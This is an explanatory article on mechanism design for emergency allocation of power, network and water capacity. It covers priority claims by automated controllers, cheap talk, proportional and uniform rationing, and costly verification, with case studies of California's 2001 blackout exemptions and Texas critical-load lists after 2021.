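# How automated controllers should claim scarce power, network and water capacity in emergencies

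## Priority claims in a shortage and why they inflate

Power grids, communications networks and water systems can each deliver only so much at once. Demand usually stays below that limit, but during a heatwave, a storm or an equipment failure it may not. The operator (the body that allots the shared capacity, such as a grid operator, a network or a water authority) then has to decide which users go short. Many of these users are controllers, which are software that runs a piece of infrastructure, such as a pumping station or a bank of batteries, and can ask for capacity without a person approving each request. Some controllers are ordinary programs that follow a few fixed rules, and some are AI agents. The operator relies on both kinds to report their own needs, and a user that overstates its needs often gets more capacity.

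Electric-car charging has the same problem on a small scale. At the California Institute of Technology, drivers on the Adaptive Charging Network use a phone app to enter how much energy they want and when they expect to leave, and software divides the available power among the cars. *Adaptive Charging Networks* (2020) covers five months of 2018 in which 54 chargers on a single transformer served 10,415 sessions. *ACN-Sim* (2020), which presents a simulator for such sites, shows that managed charging can run safely on a significantly smaller transformer than uncontrolled charging needs. A smaller transformer saves money, but the cars' combined demand can exceed its capacity.

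Suppose a fault leaves a site like this with 100 kilowatts, and three controllers need 50 each. One is charging an ambulance that has to leave in an hour. The other two are charging cars that will be parked there until evening.

A priority claim is a statement that a controller sends to obtain capacity ahead of others, about how much a user needs or how critical the need is. Criticality is the harm that follows if a user goes without capacity for a stated time. The time matters because an ambulance may lose nothing in ten minutes but a great deal in an hour. A self-declaration is a priority claim that comes from the user who benefits from it and that nobody has yet checked. Overclaiming is stating more need or criticality than is true, on purpose or by mistake, and underclaiming is failing to state real need or criticality.

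A claim can be false about quantity ("I need 50", when 30 would do) or about urgency ("I am critical", when the car can wait until midnight). A rule that corrects one can fail to correct the other. The Caltech records include both the energy drivers requested and the energy the chargers delivered, so habitual over-requesting would show up in them. False urgency is harder to detect because no meter records the harm a user would have suffered without power.

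Operators need to ask users about their needs because they can measure their own capacity and what they deliver, but not when an ambulance will leave or how long a hospital's backup battery will last, and the answers change by the hour. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and distributed its supplies according to what health facilities reported about themselves. The paper also cites the US Government Accountability Office, which reported concerns that states may have requested more supplies than they needed, and that unreliable information about demand made it harder to send supplies where the need was greatest.

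### Why a free claim loses its meaning

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it costs nothing and it affects the outcome only through the receiver's response. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm with one hard job and one easy job, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows her ability. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, she tells the truth and the firm believes her, because a mismatch would hurt them both. But if the hard job pays better, by enough that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

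In a shortage, an ambulance's controller and a commuter's controller both do better if the operator believes them when they say "I am critical". Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, states the general result that if the sender always wants the receiver to choose yes over no, every equilibrium is uninformative. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. The operator's best reply is therefore to ignore the statement, which harms the ambulance because its claim is true but it has no way to make the operator believe it.

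Interests in a shared system rarely conflict so completely, though. All three controllers lose if the transformer trips. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when interests partly conflict, the sender reports only which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in.

Wolitzky's lecture also covers a numerical version, in which a user's need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The operator wants to respond with exactly that amount, while the user wants the response to exceed it by a fixed bias $b$. If $b$ is 0.1, the user can credibly report only whether its need is below or above 0.3. The operator responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two bands. A user at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Users below 0.3 prefer to say "low" because 0.15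 is closer than 0.65 to what they want. A third band is possible only when $b$ is under 1/12. Once $b$ reaches 1/4, only one band remains and the report carries no information.

An operator that offers ten priority levels should not expect users' claims to distinguish ten degrees of need. A shortage plausibly widens the gap between what a user wants and what the operator would choose to give it, so the levels become harder to tell apart when the operator most needs them.

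The theory assumes a sender who lies whenever lying is to its advantage, but Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than that. Whether a controller lies that readily depends on who configured it and for what purpose. A program that passes on a sensor reading will report honestly as long as nobody edits it, but one that its owner has tuned to maximise uptime may overclaim even if nobody intended a lie.

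### Dividing capacity by the size of the claim

In the earlier example, three users need 50 kilowatts each and only 100 are available. The obvious way to share the power is proportional rationing, which gives each user the same fraction of its claim. If all three claim 50, each gets 33.3. If one claims 100 while the others still claim 50, the claims add up to 200 and each user gets half of what it claimed. The user that exaggerated gets the full 50 it needs, and the other two get 25 each.

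The other two users will not accept that for long. One of them can claim 150, which raises the total to 300 and that user's share to 50. The first exaggerator then drops back to 33.3, and the honest user drops to 16.7. Claims can keep rising, because the three can never all have 50 and whoever falls short can always claim more. If the software accepts no claim above 100, all three end up claiming 100. Each gets 33.3 again, and the operator cannot tell from the three identical claims how much each user needs.

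Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that retailers also inflate their orders when a supplier has too little stock. Under proportional rationing there may be no equilibrium, and then a retailer can justify any order above its real need, however large. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, had studied a milder form, in which retailers must order before anyone knows how much the factory will produce. These retailers also order more than they would if supply were unlimited, but they hold back somewhat because ample output would leave them with goods they cannot sell. Lee and colleagues warn that free returns and generous cancellation terms contribute to the gaming, and that orders from such a period can have little or even negative informational value. A controller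 that reserves 100 kilowatts and draws 50 usually faces no penalty for the unused 50, like a retailer with free returns.

*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* estimated this behavior among real buyers, using transactions from a chain of 73 stores that covered 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran short, the stores rushed to build up private stocks. The study measured how much more supplier shipments vary than customer sales, and these runs raised its measures by 6% to 19%. The effect is real but fairly modest, and much smaller than the spiral in the arithmetic above.

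*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) simulates a market in which software agents bid for computing services. An agent could gain by misreporting in 89 of 150 runs when capacity was a tenth of the full level, in 57 at a quarter, in 23 at a half, and in 2 at full capacity. The misreport that worked most often was to overstate every value by 10 to 30 percent. The figures don't show whether an agent left to itself would misreport.

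In simulations by Salamat and colleagues, a planner who wrongly assumed that users reported their needs honestly lost the most when supply was about 40% of expected demand. At that level, the planner lost 36.4% on a fairness score based on the share of each user's need that the planner met. Losses were smaller when supply was lower, because the planner's rule already held back large requests, and when supply was much higher, because users had little to gain from lying.

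### A common cap

The uniform rule prevents inflated quantities. It gives each user the smaller of its claim and a common cap, which the operator sets so that the shares use up the capacity. With claims $c_i$ and capacity 100, user $i$ receives $\min(c_i, \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ solves $\sum_i \min(c_i, \lambda) = 100$.

If all three users claim 50, the cap is 33.3. If one of them claims 100 or even a million instead, the cap and that user's share are still 33.3. If one user needs only 20 and says so, it gets 20 and the cap for the other two rises to 40. Exaggerating does not help a user below the cap, which already gets everything it wants, or a user at the cap, which gets the same share however much more it claims. Understating a user's need can only reduce its share. Sprumont (1991) proved in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* that this is the only rule that is efficient,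 anonymous and strategy-proof. Efficient means that in a shortage no user gets more than it wants, anonymous means that shares do not depend on who the claimant is, and strategy-proof means that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

Sprumont's rule needs all the claims at once, but controllers' requests tend to arrive one after another. Salamat and colleagues show that a cap fixed before each request still keeps the user honest in that case, although choosing a good cap requires a forecast of later demand.

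Lariviere and Cachon show in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* that no rule which gets retailers to order exactly what they need also maximises the retailers' total profit. In the charging example, the loss is that the ambulance receives only 33.3 kilowatts, the same as each of the two parked cars. The uniform rule takes no account of urgency, because the model includes only how much each user wants for itself, and anonymity rules out favouring the ambulance for being an ambulance. The operator could add a box marked "critical" that lifts the cap for whoever ticks it, but every user would then have a reason to tick it, and the problem would be cheap talk again.

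A second gap is that the cap applies to each claimant, so a user that can pass for two claimants gets two caps. If one of the three users registers a second controller and each of its two controllers claims 50, there are four claims, the cap falls to 25, and that user collects 50. This matters more for software than for shops because starting a second copy of a program takes much less effort than opening a second shop. A cap therefore works only if the operator knows who is behind each claim.

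### How often the operator has to check

If urgency matters and talk about it is cheap, the operator can make lying expensive. Let $G$ be what a false claim gains over the truth, $p$ the probability that the operator checks it, and $F$ the penalty that a caught user pays on top of losing the gain. A lie succeeds with probability $1-p$ and costs $F$ with probability $p$, so it does not pay when

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,F \le 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge \frac{G}{G+F}.$$

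With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, $p$ must be at least 0.2. When $p$ is 0.2, on average four out of five lies gain 10 each and the fifth loses 40, so the gains and losses cancel.

The formula is crude, but it shows where checking schemes are likely to fail. If a user caught making a false claim loses only the gain, $F$ is zero and the operator has to check every claim. If a deep shortage raises the gain from 10 to 60 while the penalty stays at 40, the required rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, when the operator's staff are busy with other work. If an inspection exposes only half of the false claims, the required rate doubles. Penalties do not deter honest mistakes, such as a bad sensor or a wrong setting. If inspectors sometimes reject true claims, a heavy penalty also gives cautious users a reason to underclaim. When a controller makes the claim, its owner pays the fine, which changes the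 next claim only if the owner reconfigures the software or the software already counts fines as a cost.

An operator can make fewer checks by choosing whom to check. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a principal who gives away a single indivisible good for free. The best scheme names a favoured user and a threshold in advance. If everyone else's claim is below the threshold, the favoured user gets the good without any check. Otherwise the principal checks the highest claimant, who gets the good only if the claim holds up. The scheme needs at most one check, but the check must come before the allocation, and a grid emergency may not leave time for it.

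Checks with penalties are one of five kinds of remedy that operators use in the cases ahead. The second is a credential, for which someone other than the claimant verifies beforehand that the user is, for example, a hospital or an ambulance station. This also prevents one user from posing as two. The third is an entitlement, a share of capacity fixed before the shortage that no claim made during the shortage can enlarge. General Motors, as Lee and colleagues report, allotted scarce models to dealers by their past sales, and delivery shares on some irrigation canals work on the same principle. The fourth is a system of prices or credits, which makes the claimant give something up. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026), a user whose request succeeds pays the lowest value it could have reported and still been accepted. Overstating the value therefore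 cannot lower the payment, and can only win the user capacity at a price above what it is worth to them. A user who understates the quantity pays for a slot too small to finish the task. The fifth is a set of service classes, each with a drawback that matters only to users it isn't meant for. For example, a fast queue may have room only for short messages, so a bulk transfer falsely labeled for that queue would get stuck.

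## California, 2001: 9,522 applications to be spared from blackouts

California tried several of these remedies together in 2001, when the state was short of electricity. In a shortage, a grid operator can deliberately cut off some users to keep the whole grid from collapsing, which is called load shedding. When areas take turns going without power, the cuts are called rotating outages. California had already had a few of these, each meant to last no more than about two hours for any one area. In May 2001, de Rouffignac's *California PUC allows business to apply for exemptions from blackouts* reported a forecast of at least 260 hours of blackouts that summer.

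The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's three large private electricity companies, already exempted hospitals, police and fire stations, prisons and some other essential users from blackouts. Nursing homes, water districts, dentists, refineries and stadiums were asking for the same protection. The commission's *Interim Opinion* (2001), which three of the five commissioners voted for, added Category M for other customers whose loss of power would endanger public health and safety. The utilities then wrote to about 600,000 non-residential customers in the last week of May, and 9,522 complete applications arrived by the 4 June deadline.

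Economic losses did not count as grounds for exemption. The state's energy commission had wanted to include any business that could show serious economic damage, but the utilities commission refused because nearly every customer loses money in a blackout and the applications would have been unmanageable. Applicants also interpreted danger to health fairly broadly. On the California Public Utilities Commission's *Application for Exemption from Rotating Power Outages* (2001), they listed hazards such as salon customers having no warm water to rinse chemicals from their hair, and animal attacks in the dark at rural hotels.

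The two commissioners who voted against the plan called it "a cruel hoax". They predicted that the commission would reject almost every applicant, and asked why businesses so essential to public safety should not have to install backup generators instead.

### Why there was so little to give away

Each utility had to keep at least 40% of its load available for rotating outages. If too many customers were exempt, the utility might not be able to shed enough load in an emergency, and the whole grid could fail. About 50% was available in early 2001, so new exemptions could cover no more than about a tenth of peak demand.

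That tenth covered few essential customers because utilities switched off whole circuits, so everyone who shared a circuit with an essential customer also kept their power. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, about 2.0 million customers of the utility PG&E were on exempt circuits, but fewer than 1,700 of them were essential. For each essential customer, more than 1,100 others were protected. If the same ratio held for all three utilities, over 5.8 million customers were exempt only because of the circuit they were on.

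Economists call this free riding, because the neighbours were protected without making any claim or bearing any cost. The commission also noted that they had less reason than other customers to save power voluntarily, since they would keep their supply either way. PG&E estimated that building a separate circuit for an essential customer would cost $500,000 to $1,000,000. If an operator can switch each controller on and off individually, this free riding disappears, and a true claim from a small clinic protects only the clinic's own load.

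People who depended on life-support machines at home could not apply. PG&E alone had about 22,000 such customers. The commission reasoned that an outage at a home endangered only the person living there, not the wider public, and that exempting homes would soon use up the circuits. It told the utilities to phone these customers when an outage was imminent.

In its *Interim Opinion on Category M Exemptions from Rotating Outages* (2001), the California Public Utilities Commission decided that it could not exempt all skilled nursing facilities and would have to choose among them. The commission assumed that the state's 1,200 facilities, which care for patients who need regular medical attention, were nearly all on different circuits. At 5 megawatts (MW) per circuit, exempting them all would remove 6,000 MW from the about 25,000 MW available for outages. The remaining 19,000 MW would be 38% of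 the 50,000 MW summer peak, below the 40% minimum.

### Turning answers into a score

The commission hired a consulting firm, Exponent, to rank the applicants. Exponent's *Recommendations Regarding Exemptions from Rotating Power Outages* (2001) describes a risk index based entirely on what applicants reported about themselves. Each applicant estimated how likely an unannounced outage was to cause minor, moderate or severe health effects or death, and how many workers and how many members of the public each outcome would affect. Applicants made separate estimates for outages of under two hours and of two to four hours.

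Exponent converted the answers into weights and combined them as follows:

$$R = \sum_{j} D_j \sum_{k} S_k \, L_{jk} \, (W_{jk} + P_{jk}).$$

Here $S_k$ is the severity of outcome $k$, scored as 0.01 for minor effects, 0.1 for moderate, 1 for severe and 10 for death. $L_{jk}$ is the likelihood of that outcome in an outage of length $j$, set at 1.6 for "unlikely", 2.6 for "somewhat likely" and 8.5 for "very likely". $W_{jk}$ and $P_{jk}$ represent the numbers of workers and members of the public on a scale from 0 for nobody to 10 for more than a thousand people, with one to three people scored as 0.02. $D_j$ is the chance that an outage has length $j$, set at 0.8 for the short length and 0.2 for the long one.

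In Exponent's worked example, an applicant scores 0.27 for expecting some injuries among its workers in a short outage, and more injuries and perhaps one to three deaths in a long one. An applicant that ticks "very likely" and "more than 1,000" for deaths among the public scores at least 850, about 3,000 times as much. Applicants lose nothing by ticking those boxes, and several estimated that an outage at their premises would kill more than 1,000 people.

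Applicants also gave nearly the same answers for both lengths of outage. Criticality depends on how long the user goes without power, so the form probably did not measure it very well, although some facilities may be in as much danger after one hour as after three.

### Comparing applicants with their peers

To find exaggerated scores, Exponent sorted the applicants into 42 business groups, such as dentists, grocery stores and blood banks. It flagged any applicant whose score was more than four standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, above its group's average. Exponent then cut each flagged score to roughly the top of the group's normal range, assuming that applicants in the same group faced similar risks.

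A high score could also be accurate, so the commission interviewed 155 of the flagged applicants and asked them to explain their answers. Only four interviews changed the final list. One medical group came off the list after admitting that it had exaggerated. Two nursing facilities also came off, one because it had backup power for more than four hours. A manufacturer went onto the list because its plant could explode in an outage.

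We cannot tell from the results whether there were only four changes in 155 because most of the extreme answers were sincere or because interviewing the same people who had filled in the forms was a weak check.

The peer comparison can also miss exaggeration when several clinics in a group do it. Exponent's rule flags scores more than four standard deviations above the group's average. Suppose that 95 of a group's 100 clinics report the same honest score and 5 report the same inflated one. Each of the 5 is then about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, so the rule flags them all. If a sixth clinic reports the inflated score, the average and the spread both rise, each of the 6 is only 3.96 standard deviations above the average, and the rule flags none of them. The size of the exaggeration doesn't change this result. In a group with fewer than 18 members, the rule can't flag anyone,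 because no score can be more than four standard deviations above the average.

Comparing applicants with their peers works best when only one of them exaggerates. This limitation may not have mattered much for California's businesses, which filled in their forms separately and in a hurry, but it would matter more for controllers. If one vendor supplies the software for half the pumping stations in a region, and the default setting overstates urgency, half the group will overclaim by the same amount and look normal.

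### A panel and 2,000 files

Exponent concluded that the risk index could not rank the applicants by itself, so it convened a panel. It wanted judges with nothing to gain, so it recruited 23 people through a market research firm rather than from among the applicants. They worked in 18 of the 31 trades under discussion and included a deputy sheriff, a veterinarian, a dentist and a grocery clerk. When they met one evening in June 2001, each sorted a deck of cards, one per trade, by how likely a blackout of one to two hours was to cause at least one serious injury or death. The panel then discussed the trades and voted on which deserved an exemption.

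Exponent checked whether the panellists favoured their own trades and found no sign of it. In 10 of the 18 trades, the panellists from that trade ranked it as more dangerous than the whole panel did, which is about what chance would produce. The panel was small, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that applicants exaggerated because an exemption was at stake rather than because people generally overrate their own work. The panel was not a fully independent check, because its members knew little about trades other than their own and the hazards printed on their cards came from the applications.

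Exponent's staff then individually read the 2,000 applications with the highest adjusted scores and removed 1,595 of them using 17 criteria. The largest group removed was 353 water districts and companies. Another 293 applicants belonged to trades that the panel had ranked low and gave no reason to think they differed from others in their trade. A further 166 health care applications showed no sign of surgery under general anaesthesia, and 91 applicants had backup power that would cover all their critical needs for more than two hours.

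Most of these criteria use a fact about the user, such as whether it owns a generator or anesthetizes patients, instead of a guess about harm. Such facts are easier to check than a forecast of deaths. But Exponent took many of them from the applicants' own forms, so an applicant who understood the rules could have left out its generator.

The panel had given water companies, together with sewage plants, more votes for exemption than any trade except dialysis centres and skilled nursing facilities. Exponent still removed water companies, partly because an older rule already let them call the electricity company during a blackout and ask for their power back, for instance to fight a fire. The commission expected the electricity company to grant any such request made in good faith.

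For water, California relied on self-declaration during the emergency. The California Public Utilities Commission later ordered the utilities to test the procedure, and PG&E warned that on some circuits an employee would have to drive to a substation to restore the power. On those circuits, an automated pumping station could send its request in a second but would still have to wait for the employee to arrive.

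### 404 exemptions, with conditions

Exponent recommended exempting 405 applicants. One had since closed its office, and the commission exempted the other 404, about 4% of all applicants, on 6 September 2001, after the utilities confirmed that they would all fit within the 40% limit. The largest group on Exponent's list was 101 outpatient dental clinics, followed by 88 skilled nursing facilities.

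Successful applicants had to sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, that their answers were true. Some had not signed by September, and the commission gave them another 60 days. A penalty deters false claims only if someone is likely to discover them, which would have been difficult here. The form asked applicants to swear that their answers were "true and valid to the extent possible", and most of the answers that raised a score were predictions. A business that calls a death "very likely" has not clearly lied if nobody dies. Perjury also requires a person to sign. A controller's owner could sign once for its settings, but would then be responsible for every claim the software later made.

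The exemptions were due to expire after 24 months. The commission explained that businesses change and that an exempt business has little reason to buy a generator. It also did not want the exemption to become part of a business's value. An expiry date limits how long a user can profit from a false claim, though it does not expose the claim. It also ends claims that were once true but have gone out of date.

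### The nursing homes that reported little danger

The panel ranked dialysis centres and skilled nursing facilities as the two most dangerous places to lose power. But only 29 of the 220 dialysis centres and 88 of the 568 nursing facilities that applied got onto the list, because most of them had reported low risks in their applications.

Exponent offered several explanations. The panellists may not have understood how these facilities cope with an outage. The facilities also had fewer people at risk than, say, an emergency service. Or they may have reported their risks accurately while other applicants exaggerated. Finally, managers may have been afraid to write that patients might die in their care, because a lawyer could later use the statement against them.

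The last explanation is plausible, and the commission had given managers more reason to be cautious. It told customers by letter that it would pass any claim of danger to the state's emergency and workplace safety agencies, and the public could read most of the answers. These measures probably discouraged some applicants from inventing dangers, but a nursing home that reported a real one also risked an inspection or a lawsuit. A few applicants in various trades reported risks that added up to zero.

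Underclaiming can be as harmful as overclaiming. In Texas in 2021, gas sites that had never registered as critical lost power. In California, several rejected businesses complained that others offering similar services had won exemptions. The California Public Utilities Commission agreed that the services looked similar, but replied that the businesses had given materially different answers on the form. Two clinics doing the same work could therefore be treated differently if one described it more cautiously.

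The commission solved the problem for nursing homes within about a year, without asking them for more information. The utilities found that 691 circuits served the facilities, and that 467 of these were already exempt because they also served another essential customer. Protecting every licensed skilled nursing facility would therefore remove only 224 more circuits from the outage pool, not 1,200. PG&E would still have 40.6% of its load available for outages, just above the minimum, and the other two utilities would have more.

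The California Public Utilities Commission then moved all of these facilities into the same category as hospitals. It defined them by their state health licence because a business might partly choose its own label in a trade association's list or an industry code. Since the licence replaced self-declaration, a facility's classification no longer depended on its manager's fear of lawsuits or skill at filling in forms. For this group, the utilities' circuit maps and a public register were more useful than the whole application process, although neither would show that a particular home's generator had broken down that morning.

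### Whether a blackout ever tested the list

The commission had set up Category M to protect people in the summer of 2001, but the exemptions came too late. The utilities had ten days from 6 September to change their outage plans, and longer for customers who had not yet signed. According to Brattle's *2020 CAISO Blackouts and Beyond* (2021), California's next outages caused by a supply shortage after 2001 came in August 2020. A shortage could therefore have tested the list only in the last months of 2001, and the commission mentioned no such test when it explained why it was closing the category.

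The exemptions lapsed in September 2003. The commission decided not to renew them, calling the process expensive and burdensome, and abolished Category M so that nobody would keep expecting to use it. The records therefore show how California chose among claims, but not whether it chose well, because no one could compare outcomes at the 404 exempted businesses with outcomes at those it turned down.

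### What the theory of costly checks recommends

California's problem resembles one that Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman studied in 2014. In the best scheme for that problem, the allocator names a favoured applicant and a threshold in advance. A small example shows how the scheme works and where the threshold comes from.

Suppose the commission has one exemption to give, and a dialysis centre, a dental surgery and a foundry all want it. For each, the harm an exemption would prevent is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. An inspection reveals the true figure and costs 0.8 on the same scale. The commission names the dialysis centre as the favourite and sets the threshold at 3.2.

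If the surgery claims 3 and the foundry claims 2, their claims are worth 2.2 and 1.2 after subtracting the cost of an inspection. Both are below 3.2, so the favourite, the dialysis centre, gets the exemption without an inspection, whatever it claimed. If the surgery claims 7 instead, its claim is worth 6.2, and the dialysis centre no longer gets the exemption automatically. The commission inspects whichever of the three made the highest claim. If the dialysis centre claimed 6, the commission inspects the surgery and exempts it if the 7 is true.

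Nobody gains by lying. The surgery and the foundry can win only by passing an inspection. An exaggerated claim would fail it, and a claim that is too low can only make them lose. When the dialysis centre wins without an inspection, its claim has no effect. In every other case, it too can win only by passing one. The scheme needs no fines because the inspection comes before anyone receives anything.

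The threshold is the point at which comparing the applicants is just worth the expense. Let $t$ be the favourite's true harm, $c$ the cost of an inspection and $v$ the threshold. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(t - c,\; v)] = \mathbb{E}[t].$$

The right-hand side is the commission's expected value from exempting the favourite without a comparison, which is 5 in the example. The left-hand side is its expected value from comparing the favourite with a rival whose claim is worth exactly $v$. The favourite's harm has a 40% chance of being below 4, in which case the rival wins and the exemption is worth 3.2. In the other 60% of cases the harm averages 7, or 6.2 after subtracting the inspection cost. Since $0.4 \times 3.2 + 0.6 \times 6.2 = 5$, the two sides are equal. If an inspection cost 1.8, the threshold would rise to 4.2, and the commission would inspect less often.

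California departed from this scheme most clearly in whom it checked. Under the theory, every winner except an unchallenged favourite has passed an inspection. The commission interviewed applicants whose scores stood out from their peers', so a business that exaggerated moderately could win an exemption after Exponent had only read its form and confirmed its account number. The perjury statement was meant to make up for some of this, but when the claim is a prediction, the threat of a penalty is a poor substitute for checking it in advance.

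Hospitals and police stations held something like the favourite's position, since they kept their power without having to prove how much harm an outage would do. Unlike the favourite, they could not lose this protection to a rival, however high its claim. This made the system simple to run in an emergency, but it also protected a hospital's least urgent uses ahead of a dialysis centre's most urgent ones.

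The model's single good is also a poor match for a grid. Protecting one more clinic on an already exempt circuit takes nothing from the pool, while protecting one on another circuit may remove 5 MW. An operator that ranks applicants by need alone before looking at their circuits will turn down some that it could have protected without shrinking the pool. The nursing homes that shared circuits with other essential customers were in this position.

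Finally, the theory assumes that a claim has no consequences except through the allocation. That assumption fails for a nursing home whose manager worries about lawsuits, and no threshold will induce the manager to report the home's true need. Owners of automated controllers have the same worry. If a controller's messages to the grid operator can become evidence in court, its owner has a reason to configure it to underclaim.

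## Texas since 2021: deciding which gas sites and data centres keep power

During a power shortage in Texas in February 2021, the list of critical users proved much too short. Freezing weather disabled power stations and gas wells just as demand for heating rose. The federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid (NERC) reported in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered load shedding that lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 MW.

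Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and many sites that produce, process and move the gas run on electricity. Suppose a compressor station, which pushes gas along a pipeline, uses 5 MW and delivers fuel for 200 MW of generation. If a utility cuts power to the station, demand falls by 5 MW at once, but the grid loses 200 MW of generation when the gas already in the pipeline runs down.

Utilities kept lists of critical sites to exempt from power cuts, but most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on them. ERCOT told the utilities how many megawatts to cut, and the utilities chose the circuits. Only the gas companies knew how much their sites mattered, and they had to apply for critical status. In written answers to Congress, ERCOT (2021) put "the sole responsibility" for applying on the owners. Christi Craddick, chair of the Railroad Commission,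 the state's oil and gas regulator, blamed ERCOT for not understanding that power stations needed a continuous flow of gas (CBS News, *At Texas Capitol Hearing, Oncor CEO Explains Whose Lights Stayed On*).

The application form probably made the underclaiming worse. Until March 2021 it excluded "field services", and FERC and NERC thought this could have deterred gas producers from applying, even if their sites were important. Load shedding had already been one of three main causes of lost gas production in a smaller freeze in 2011.

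### How much gas the power cuts cost

FERC and NERC attributed 58% of the fall in gas production between 8 and 20 February to freezing and other weather effects, such as icy roads. They attributed 23.5% to loss of electricity in one passage of their report and 21.5% in another. Both storm damage and load shedding cut power to gas sites, and the investigators could not separate their effects.

The timing suggests that load shedding was not the main problem. In the 24 hours to 9 a.m. on 15 February, loss of power accounted for 18.1% of the decline in production, although load shedding had been under way for less than eight of those hours. On 17 February, the worst day for gas, the share was 21.6%. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had failed or cut their output before load shedding began.

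Gas supply problems caused 27.3% of failures and cutbacks at generating units. If loss of power explains the same share of those problems as it does of lost gas production, it caused about 6% of the failures and cutbacks, and load shedding caused an unknown part of that 6%. This estimate is crude because it ignores contracts, gas storage and the size of each unit, but it suggests that a complete list of gas sites would have made the crisis somewhat milder without preventing it.

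### Too few circuits left to rotate

Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas and much of west Texas, had planned for 30-minute outages separated by much longer periods with power. Instead, the outages lasted longer than the periods with power. During the outages, Oncor told customers that it had disconnected all available non-critical load and often could not rotate the outages.

Oncor's chief executive, Allen Nye, told the Texas Senate that about 40% of customers had kept power while the outages fell on about 50%. Nye said a home on the same circuit as a hospital or an emergency call centre was exempt from rotation, as in California. Nye's own home turned out to be on a protected circuit, and Nye told the company to cut it off, which also cut off the neighbours.

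Exempting hospitals only partly explains why Oncor couldn't include all its circuits in planned outages. *Addressing Resilience of Texas Electrical Grid and Beyond* (2021), a set of answers by panellists, puts only 9% of the circuits in the exempt group. Another 40%, carrying a quarter of the load, had relays that disconnect them automatically if the grid's frequency drops, which happens when demand exceeds supply. These circuits are the last defence against a total blackout, and if a utility has already switched them off by hand, the relays have nothing left to cut. That left 51% of circuits for planned outages.

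Let $d$ be the share of demand that a utility has to cut and $s$ the share on circuits that can take turns losing power. Each of those circuits is then without power for a fraction $d/s$ of the time. ERCOT's orders reached 28% of its peak load. At that level, if half of a utility's load can rotate, each circuit is off for 56% of the time, or about 34 minutes in every hour. If new exemptions shrink the rotating share to 40%, that rises to 42 minutes. If the share falls to 28%, the rotating circuits stay off for as long as the cuts remain at that level.

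A long list of critical users can therefore make other users critical too. The panellists noted that water pumping stations can tolerate short outages followed by long periods with power, but not extended outages. A pumping station that needed no exemption from a 30-minute outage did need one once rotation stopped. An automated controller could report this change as it happened, whereas a register that owners update twice a year could not show it until the next update.

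### From 64 registrations to 1,290

Before the storm, Oncor had 35 gas sites on its list. Nye told the Senate that owners phoned during the outages and Oncor added 168 more sites and "turned them all on immediately". Many others followed after the storm. *TDSP Perspective of Critical Load*, by AEP, CenterPoint, Oncor and TNMP, gives the number of premises that each utility had registered as critical because they supply gas for power generation.

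| Utility | 1 February 2021 | August 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AEP | 11 | 171 |
| CenterPoint | 16 | 34 |
| Oncor | 35 | 920 |
| TNMP | 2 | 165 |
| Total | 64 | 1,290 |

Some of this increase must have come from important sites that had not registered before. Their owners had seen in the storm what an unregistered site could lose, and the revised form invited gas producers to apply. But owners of unimportant sites also had a reason to register. The figures are consistent with either explanation, or a mixture.

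The utilities said they knew little about the business behind a meter beyond very broad rate classes. They also said one meter could serve several different loads, so a gas compressor and the office next to it might look like a single critical customer. The utilities concluded that they needed a way to rank the registered sites, because there were now too many to treat alike.

### Which gas sites count as critical

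Senate Bill 3 became law in Texas in June 2021. It required the Railroad Commission to work with the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, on rules for designating critical gas sites. Only sites prepared to operate in a weather emergency could qualify. The law also set up a committee to map the electricity supply chain, so that officials would know which gas sites the power stations depended on.

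The Railroad Commission's first draft, published that October, covered the whole gas supply chain, from wells to the disposal of salty wastewater. The commission argued that during the storm "every molecule of gas was important". It estimated that the rule would apply to about 6,200 operators, whose sites would all automatically count as critical.

The utilities objected that a list of everything would not help them choose. In their *Joint Transmission and Distribution Utility Initial Comments* (2021), Oncor, CenterPoint, AEP Texas and Texas-New Mexico Power pointed out that they had a finite number of circuits for load shedding, while Texas had more than 250,000 oil and gas wells. They proposed three tiers:

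- Tier 1 would contain sites that directly supplied power stations or the most essential customers of local gas companies, along with gas transport and storage.
- Tier 2 would contain wells, processing plants and supporting sites that handled substantial volumes of gas. Utilities might have to protect these in a very deep or long emergency.
- Tier 3 would contain the small sites. Utilities would cut these in most emergencies, but could restore them faster if they knew where they were.

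A minimum level of production would separate Tier 2 from Tier 3. The utilities left the figure to the Railroad Commission because they did not know enough about gas production to choose it.

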